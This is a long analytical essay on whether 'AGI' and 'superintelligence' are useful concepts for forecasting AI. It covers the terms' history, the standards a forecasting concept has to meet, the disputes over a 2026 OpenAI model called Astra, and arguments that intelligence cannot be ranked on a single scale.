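# Are "AGI" and "superintelligence" useful concepts for forecasting AI in the near term?

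## What the terms mean and what a forecast needs from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do only one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well it does them. Examples include playing chess, filtering spam, and reading the zip code on an envelope. None of these terms has an official definition, and people who use them disagree about the details.

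Company heads, researchers and professional forecasters often forecast AI progress by naming the year in which AGI or superintelligence will arrive, so it matters whether the terms are definite enough to have an arrival date. Some philosophers, AI researchers and policy analysts doubt that they are. People also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026, and that some researchers think today's machines do not qualify.

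### Where the words come from

The oldest and most ambitious of the ideas comes from the statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good also held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

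The programs that engineers could build were nothing like this. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote in 2005 that the era of "narrow AI" was well under way, by which he meant AI that performs a specific function at human level or better. So narrow AI is not the same as weak AI. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, outplayed people at chess and could do nothing else. A self-driving car can drive to city hall, but as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, it could not submit a legal chess move even if someone held the board up to its camera.

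The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud applied it to systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason from general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because human fatigue, mistakes and resistance to orders had so far held back the pace of arms races.

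Gubrud's phrase did not spread. According to Ben Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it independently in about 2002. Goertzel and his fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel saw two drawbacks in that term. Its opposite is "weak AI", which he considered a needlessly insulting label for a machine like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a different thesis, discussed by John Searle, about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

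Goertzel liked that the term echoed psychology's "g factor", or general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across different tests. Psychologists hope to measure it with IQ tests. He also acknowledged the term's weak points, which are that no real intelligence is totally general and that, outside highly abstract mathematics, nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

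The term began as a book title and a name for a small research community, at a time when, as Goertzel told Musser, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst, pointed out in 2026 that in the early 2000s "general" distinguished a distant ambition from programs that each did one thing. Nobody had to define the exact boundary to make that distinction.

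People with different purposes later wrote more exact definitions, several of which Toner lists. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. The definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the system must do them, and whether the ability to learn counts.

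The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1997) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition no longer mentions the best human brains, and it doesn't specify whose interest determines which domains matter.

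### The progression that joins them

Most people who use these terms arrange them in a sequence. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual story as three eras: a long one in which AI is narrow and inferior to humans, a brief one in which AGI matches them, and a mysterious one in which superintelligence exceeds them. Kurzweil expected engineers to reach the second era by broadening narrow AI, combining more and more methods until its performance became flexible. Bostrom's book distinguishes more levels. The most advanced AI of 2014 was far below the human baseline. A machine might later reach rough parity with that baseline, and then with the combined intellect of all humanity. If its abilities kept growing, it would reach "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that combined intellect.

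This sequence assumes that all intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence. The model concerns ranking, not speed. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and draws it as a curve that shoots upward over time has usually assumed the linear model, because the vertical axis needs a single measure of intelligence.

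Even people who believe in AGI have reservations about the sequence. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict text, were barely articulate but could address almost any subject. Musser concludes that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, so a machine could be general years before it was very good at anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes roughly this view and thinks AGI arrived with the early language models. Gubrud doubted that there would be a human-level stage. In the paper that introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence", he predicted that AI systems would probably evolve through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

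### What people forecast with the words

The most familiar kind of forecast is a date of arrival. Bostrom's 1997 paper, for example, argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carrying about 100 signals a second at some 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had estimated only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's architecture to begin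 imitating it.

Anyone can check the hardware part of that forecast against the published speeds of supercomputers. The superintelligence part is harder to check, because an observer in 2033 would have to judge whether some machine was much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills, and two careful observers might well disagree.

A conditional forecast has the form "once we have AGI, then..." and doesn't need a date. Good's intelligence explosion is one example. Another, from Gubrud's paper, is that if rival states acquire both AGI and machines that can build almost anything from molecules up, including copies of themselves, each state will feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first. Toner describes this use of "AGI" as predicting a phase change, a point after which the world works differently.

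Toner also identifies a looser use, in which the speaker means only that AI is nowhere near its ceiling and that much progress is still to come. A vague word is enough for this use as long as what it refers to is far away, because the listener only needs to understand the general direction of progress.

People often mix these uses in conversation. Someone who says "AGI by 2030 will put most office workers out of a job" is predicting both when AGI will arrive and what will happen if it does, so AGI has to mean the same thing in both predictions. But the speaker may have got the date by extending a trend in exam scores, and the consequence by imagining a machine that could replace any employee. In that case the predictions are about different machines, and the speaker hasn't yet shown that a machine with high enough exam scores could replace any employee.

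### Resolvability, projectibility and decision relevance

One requirement for a forecasting concept is resolvability, which means that later observers can agree on whether the forecast event happened. Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test, which is associated with Ronald Howard of Stanford University. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every physical fact about the future, but refuses to exercise any judgement, could answer it without first asking what it meant. "Will next summer be hot in Madrid?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how hot, on how many days, and measured where. "Will the thermometer at Madrid airport record 38°C or more on at least ten days between June 1 and August 31?" passes.

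A concept can pass the clarity test and still be useless, because the cases already seen may not support conclusions about new ones. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls a property "projectible" when they do. Conducting electricity is projectible for copper, because finding that one piece conducts is a reason to think that the next piece will. Being a third son is also easy to check, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that the next man is. Goodman's famous invented example is "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, but nobody concludes that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

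Goodman proposed that people rightly rely on predicates with a record of successful use in past predictions. For AI forecasts, we can extend this slightly and ask whether knowing that a concept applies to a system lets us reliably infer what else is true of it. "Human-level" has a long record of supporting such inferences about people. A person who can draft a contract can almost certainly also read a bus timetable and remember yesterday's meeting. "AGI" has no comparable record, because there is not yet a system that people agree is AGI, from which they could learn what else tends to be true of such systems.

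The remaining requirement is decision relevance, which means that crossing the threshold should change what people do. Suppose a town sits behind a levee six metres high. If the river is forecast to rise above six metres, the mayor should order an evacuation. A forecast that it will rise above two metres is just as easy to check on the same gauge, but nobody needs to act on it. A threshold can be relevant to decisions even if nothing changes abruptly there. The risk of a crash rises smoothly with the alcohol in a driver's blood, but the legal limit matters to drivers because the police enforce it. Similarly, governments or companies could make a definition of AGI matter by writing it into a law or a contract, whether or not anything special happened to AI at that point.

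A term can meet one of these requirements and fail another. "A hot summer" supports many sound inferences, about electricity demand for instance, even though it fails the clarity test, while "third son" passes the test and supports almost none. Different forecasts also depend on different requirements. A predicted arrival date is useless without resolvability. A conditional forecast depends above all on projectibility, because it claims that certain other things will be true once AGI exists, and it is worth making chiefly if those things call for action. The claim that much progress is still to come can hold even if the terms meet none of the three requirements.

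### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

An everyday word's vagueness need not make it useless, since scientists have often started from a vague word and replaced it with something better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one "explication", and he set standards for it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (help people state many general laws), and be as simple as the other requirements allow.

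One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which in an older everyday sense included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept was less similar to the old one, but zoologists accepted this because far more generalizations hold for the animals that remain. Another example is the replacement of "warm" with temperature. Carnap held that an explication is not correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory. If he is right, there is no answer to what AGI "really" means, though there is one to whether a proposed definition would be useful to forecasters.

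A forecaster who defines the arrival of AGI as a system passing some list of tests is offering an explication. Making such a definition exact is easy, but it can still fail on similarity, if a system passes the tests and almost everyone denies that it is what they meant by AGI, or on fruitfulness, if passing the tests is weak evidence of what else the system can do.

The history of temperature suggests that explication is likely to work when different measures of a concept closely agree. Mercury and alcohol thermometers do not agree perfectly, but they agree closely enough to suggest that both respond to the same thing. Rival definitions of AGI might have agreed in a similar way. In Toner's account, if AI had improved smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, a single system might have met all the definitions at about the same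 time, and the choice between them would hardly have mattered. But AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so Toner expects large gaps between the dates at which AI meets one definition and the next.

### Separate doubts

Critics of the two concepts make several complaints that are easy to confuse. The mildest is that the words are vague. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings and says the vagueness was harmless while AGI was far off, but that today's systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

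The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics, defend the concept against this complaint in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their examples are humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not. This seems right about classification, but it helps less with forecasting a date of arrival, because such a date is a claim about when AI crosses the boundary, and clear cases on either side can be many years apart.

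A deeper objection is that the terms don't refer to any single quantity. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, replying to Chen and colleagues in *Turing cycles* (2026), calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether, because intelligence has too many dimensions for any one ranking to be better than its rivals. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. If these critics are right, defining AGI exactly would make the term less vague but no more projectible, just as a sharper definition of phlogiston would not have helped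 the chemists. This conclusion is an inference from their arguments, since Magnus, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are writing about intelligence and not about how to forecast dates.

The remaining objection is that the thresholds do not matter, even if intelligence has a scale. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider contrasts AGI with what she calls savant systems, which are superhuman at some things and worse than ordinary adults at others. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel summarize her view, anyone who expects AI to behave just like a human before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because a humanlike stage might never come.

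## Why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023, for example, a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a leading language model. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, recounts that the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

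Disputes like this one suggest an argument against forecasting AGI at all. The several definitions of AGI have different requirements, and AI abilities develop unevenly, so AI will probably meet those definitions years apart. "AGI by 2030" is therefore a different prediction under each definition, and a listener can't tell which one the speaker means.

### Definitions that AI meets at different times

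Few people dispute that definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI alone has defined it both as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In the Taipei Times in April 2025, the journalist Gideon Lichfield wrote that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI seemed to mean AI that does Nobel Prize-level work; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, AI that thinks like a human in all respects; Yann LeCun, then at Meta, AI that can operate in the physical world; and Elon Musk, AI "smarter than the smartest human".

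The same people disagreed about timing. Altman, Amodei and Musk expected AGI, or something like it, within a couple of years, while Hassabis and LeCun thought it was at least five to ten years away. Different expectations about research may explain part of that gap, and different definitions probably explain some of it too, because finding your way around a building site is a different achievement from doing prize-winning chemistry on paper. The dates alone don't show how much each contributes.

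Having several definitions of AGI would do little harm if AI met them all at about the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once expected that to happen. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls thinking there would be a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but says "it hasn't played out like that at all".

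By early 2026, Toner could point to serious people who had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and to others who thought it was at least a decade away. Those who say AGI is here and those who say it isn't are judging the same systems, so they must disagree about what those systems can do or about what AGI requires, and not only about how future research will go.

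Differences in how people define AGI can change a forecast even when the forecasters agree about the technology. Suppose ten forecasters all expect AI to outperform humans at most office work in 2029, and at most physical work as well in 2041. Six of them call the 2029 system AGI, and four reserve the term for the 2041 system. Their average date for AGI is about 2034, a year in which none of them expects a major change. If two of the four later adopt the looser definition, the average falls to about 2031. A newspaper could easily report this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than experts thought, although none of the forecasters has changed their mind about the technology.

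### Useful from a distance

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings, which explains why people put up with these differences for so long. When AI systems were far from the cloud, the term was still useful for indicating a direction. It no longer is, because the best systems are now inside the cloud. Toner doesn't object to all fuzzy concepts, and lists love, justice and freedom among the useful ones.

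Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways, but it was clearly general in a way that earlier AI had not been. People kept the term and coined another, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", for the systems they already had. Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Toner calls a word that allows this confusion "actively anti-helpful" and would rather people name the specific milestone they mean.

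In a conversation, a listener can easily ask what the speaker means by "AGI", but most people see AGI forecasts in headlines or survey averages, where there is nobody to ask.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accepts that the term "AGI" has become more ambiguous but denies that the idea was ever incoherent. He compares it to a drive to the Bay Area. For someone leaving Los Angeles, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination, since all of it lies in roughly the same direction. Near the end of the drive, the driver needs to know whether the passengers want San Jose, Oakland or San Francisco, but that doesn't mean the Bay Area doesn't exist.

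This comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers from today's disagreements that researchers twenty years ago were using a meaningless term. It also shows why disagreement over definitions became a bigger problem as AI improved. San Jose and San Francisco are about 50 miles apart, which is a small part of a drive of nearly 400 miles but most of the last 60. If AI meets the various definitions of AGI over, say, fifteen years, that spread would hardly have mattered to a forecaster in 1970, but it is three times as long as the period covered by a five-year forecast made today.

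Unlike a driver with a map, AI developers don't know in what order their systems will meet the remaining definitions of AGI, or how long each will take.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after a briefing for reporters. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a more guarded part of the briefing from the technology site The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger,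 referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Fox Business reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). He did so in a post on X on September 6 that also congratulated OpenAI on getting from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, according to *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same report adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently told a podcast that AGI was at best a very poorly defined term, and had been tempted to call it an irrelevant marketing term. OpenAI's president said within a few weeks of Altman's remarks that the company had probably built AGI, even though Altman had questioned whether the word meant much.

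These statements are hard to check because it is unclear what would make them false. Reporters who covered the launch compared Brockman's claim with different OpenAI definitions. Constantin cited the one about being generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, cited the one about economically valuable work. A system could plausibly meet one definition but not the other, for instance if it answered almost any question better than most people but couldn't do the many jobs that require hands.

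In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, Brockman said he thought AI was about to cross "most people's AGI threshold", with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. This claim is easier to test because it is a prediction about how people use a word. A pollster could show people what Astra can do and ask whether they would call it AGI.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents AGI researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society also compared Astra's known results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests require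 a machine to do ordinary jobs or make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

Astra's scores varied widely between tests. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. It concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

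The society also asked what counts as one system. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. The society noted that when a company demonstrates abilities with several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. A forecaster who predicts that "AI" will match humans at most tasks by some date may be counting the abilities of all AI systems together, whereas "an AGI" would need to have those abilities in a single system.

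People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they look at the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Brockman announced that Astra had saturated the test. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that there may never be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

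Musser asked three other researchers what today's systems still lack. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks they lack nothing essential. Language models learn only to predict the next word, but doing this well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

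| Who judged | What they looked for | Verdict on Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | No fixed test, though he expects AI to cross most people's threshold about now | Probably AGI, but users can decide | Fried, Stratechery |
| Huang | Nothing stated | AGI | 凤凰网 |
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability that comes with mastering language | AGI, as the first language models already were | Musser |
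| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than humans from much less reading | Not yet AGI | Musser |
| Goertzel | A creative spark | Not yet AGI | Musser |
| ARC Prize | Efficient learning in unfamiliar environments | Meaningful progress, no claim of AGI | ACS |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach were speaking about current language models in general, so their verdicts on Astra are inferred from those remarks. Better information about Astra would probably change few of these verdicts. Bach could accept all its scores and still object to the amount of data behind them, and Agüera y Arcas could accept that it lacks a creative spark without changing his verdict.

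Aguilera Briones examined the same pattern more systematically. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological tests, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and on graded levels of depth and breadth of ability. The paper reached no verdict under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about whether AI could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for Astra. The results are better evidence that the choice of definition can decide the answer than they are for any single verdict.

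### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

The word "AGI" is unclear in three ways, which affect forecasts differently. The most familiar is vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary. "Bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Asking speakers what they mean by "bald" doesn't produce a number, because they don't have one in mind. The definition of AGI as AI that roughly matches humans at most cognitive tasks is vague in the same way, since nobody has said exactly how close the match must be or how many tasks count as "most".

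AGI is an ambiguous term because one speaker uses it to mean AI that can do most paid work and another uses it to mean AI that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. The word "billion" is ambiguous too, since it meant a million million in older British usage and means a thousand million today. Both meanings of "billion" are precise, so a reader who knows which one the writer intended will understand the number.

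People who use a contested word know that others apply it differently, and they argue that their own use is right. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some of these words "essentially contested", drawing examples from politics, art and morality. Calling a country a democracy, for instance, usually praises it as well as describing it, so two people can know the same facts about its elections and courts and still disagree about whether it deserves the name. According to Aguilera Briones, "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. It expresses approval, has many components, and can be applied differently as new cases arise. Gallie also required the rival parties to recognize a shared example from which their uses derive, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition.

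Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give the most detailed account of what people disagree about. They treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Anyone defining AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, includes other things that people value but excludes physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. They conclude that these choices are political and social as well as technical, and that large companies should not make them alone.

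Definitions also differ on whether AGI must work as a human mind does or only achieve similar results. In Brockman's Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a language model that keeps learning, and noted that current systems compensate by writing things down. Brockman answered that a system needs to be able to learn from its user and adapt, and that whether it stores memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail. They agreed about how the system worked, so the remaining question was whether taking notes is a kind of learning or a substitute for it, which benchmark scores can't answer.

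People may also have reasons to prefer one answer. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, has declared twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Aguilera Briones argues that people should treat a definition whose author profits from it as they would a safety standard written by the company it regulates, though the profit doesn't make the definition false.

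Vagueness harms a forecast more the longer AI remains in the borderline area. If AI passed from clearly below the human level to clearly above it in six months, the lack of a sharp boundary wouldn't matter to forecasters, because no AGI forecast is accurate to within six months. Ambiguity about which definition a forecaster is using is worse, because two people who forecast AGI in 2028 and 2040 may expect exactly the same events, while two who both say 2030 may expect very different ones. Ambiguity is also the easiest problem to fix, because forecasters only have to state their definition.

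Disagreement about what AGI means doesn't directly harm a forecast that states its own definition, because anyone can list tests and predict when AI will pass them. When a system passes, that settles the forecaster's question. But it won't settle the public argument about whether AGI has arrived, because people who never accepted the tests will deny that anything important has happened. These consequences are inferences from the accounts of Gallie and of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, neither of which discusses dated forecasts.

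### Whether clear cases are enough

Defenders of the concept can reply that nearly every useful word is vague. Biologists use "species" and lawyers use "reasonable" without precise boundaries, and Chen and colleagues argue that clear cases are enough to give "general intelligence" a meaning. People also make good dated forecasts with vague words. A parent can sensibly predict that a baby will be walking by Christmas, even though there is no exact moment when a baby starts to walk.

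The parent's forecast works because the baby will spend only a few weeks between clearly not walking and clearly walking. For AGI, the borderline period has already lasted about four years, if it began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it hasn't ended, since informed people still disagree about whether Astra qualifies. A prediction of AGI within the next five years is about the same systems that people can't agree how to classify, so clear cases elsewhere don't settle whether it came true.

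A 1975 proposal by the philosopher Kit Fine can rescue the reply. Fine proposed that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The same rule suits a word with several definitions. "AGI existed in 2015" is then false, because no system of that year met any serious definition. "AGI existed in September 2026" is neither true nor false, which fits the table of verdicts on Astra fairly well. A forecaster who wants a definite answer could predict when AI will satisfy every acceptable definition.

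Requiring AI to meet every accepted definition of AGI makes the forecast more definite, but it also changes what is being forecast, because the date then depends on the most demanding definition. If that definition requires consciousness, observers may never agree that AI has met it. If the forecaster excludes that definition, somebody has to decide which definitions are acceptable, and people disagree about that too.

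A clear case of AGI may also come too late to guide decisions. When OpenAI released Astra, it judged that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and neither decision required knowing whether Astra was AGI.

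## Whether intelligence can be placed on one scale

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, so they seem to need a common measure that applies to both. There may be no such measure, which would be a more serious problem than vagueness. In that case, even if the people who disagreed about Astra had agreed on the wording "as intelligent as a human", there would have been no fact to settle their disagreement.

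### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin by defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Computer scientists who believe in AGI use similar definitions, so they have little reason to object to this one.

Goals and environments are extremely numerous, and no finite being succeeds in all of them. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. A system can also be good at one kind of goal and bad at another. Intelligence therefore varies along very many dimensions.

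To turn these dimensions into one score, somebody has to sort the goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and choose a formula for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no way of doing this is privileged, which makes any single score arbitrary. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will "always be a Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

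Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single ability underlies all the others. If one did, the composite could be defended as a measure of it, just as different thermometers all measure temperature. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people are predisposed to various specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose one. They also ask where vision belongs, since picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear why this should be part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. IQ tests don't settle the matter, because even if puzzle-solving goes along with wider abilities in people, that shows only that they go together in one species.

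Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a less technical version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that no single AI will do everything better than people do.

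Kelly also expects a general-purpose mind to lose to specialized ones, because engineers can't optimize everything at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't rely on this argument. It looks less convincing now that versions of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, and rewritten a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists both among recent achievements of AI. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

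### How the weights change the answer

The scoring method can matter a great deal. Suppose a human scores 60 on each of three families of tasks, and an AI scores 95, 90 and 20.

| How to combine the scores | Human | AI | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 68 | AI |
| Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | 60 | 56 | Human |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 56 | Human |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores together and takes the cube root, so a very low score lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. If the first two families have equal weight, the AI is ahead as long as the third has less than about 45% of the total weight.

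The average also depends on how the tasks are sorted into families. If someone divides the third family into three smaller ones, and the AI scores 20 on each, its equal-weight average over the five families drops to 49, even though the AI hasn't changed.

Now suppose the AI's third score rises by five points a year and its other two stay the same. With equal weights, it has already passed the human. By the geometric mean, it will pass the human in about a year, and with the unequal weights, in a year and a half. If it has to match the human on every family, that will take eight years. Four forecasters could therefore agree about everything this system will ever do and still give four different dates for human-level AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't draw this conclusion.

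Real scores can behave the same way. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) averaged another team's ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5 in different ways. The ratings cover ten areas, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory, and 100% means human proficiency. The ordinary average is 58%, the geometric mean is 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more heavily, is zero.

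Most of the drop comes from long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. The 16% depends on the size of that number. Using 1% instead would have given nearly 40%.

Fourati penalizes low scores because strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another. A system with no lasting memory, for example, may be unable to make full use of its reasoning. This suggests that the formula should depend on the work. An ordinary average suits a collection of separate jobs that each need one ability, while a formula that penalizes low scores suits a job that needs all of them at once. The choice of formula is less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel imply, but only once the system's purpose is specified.

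### The trouble with "human level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to the human level as a mark on the scale, which they call shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

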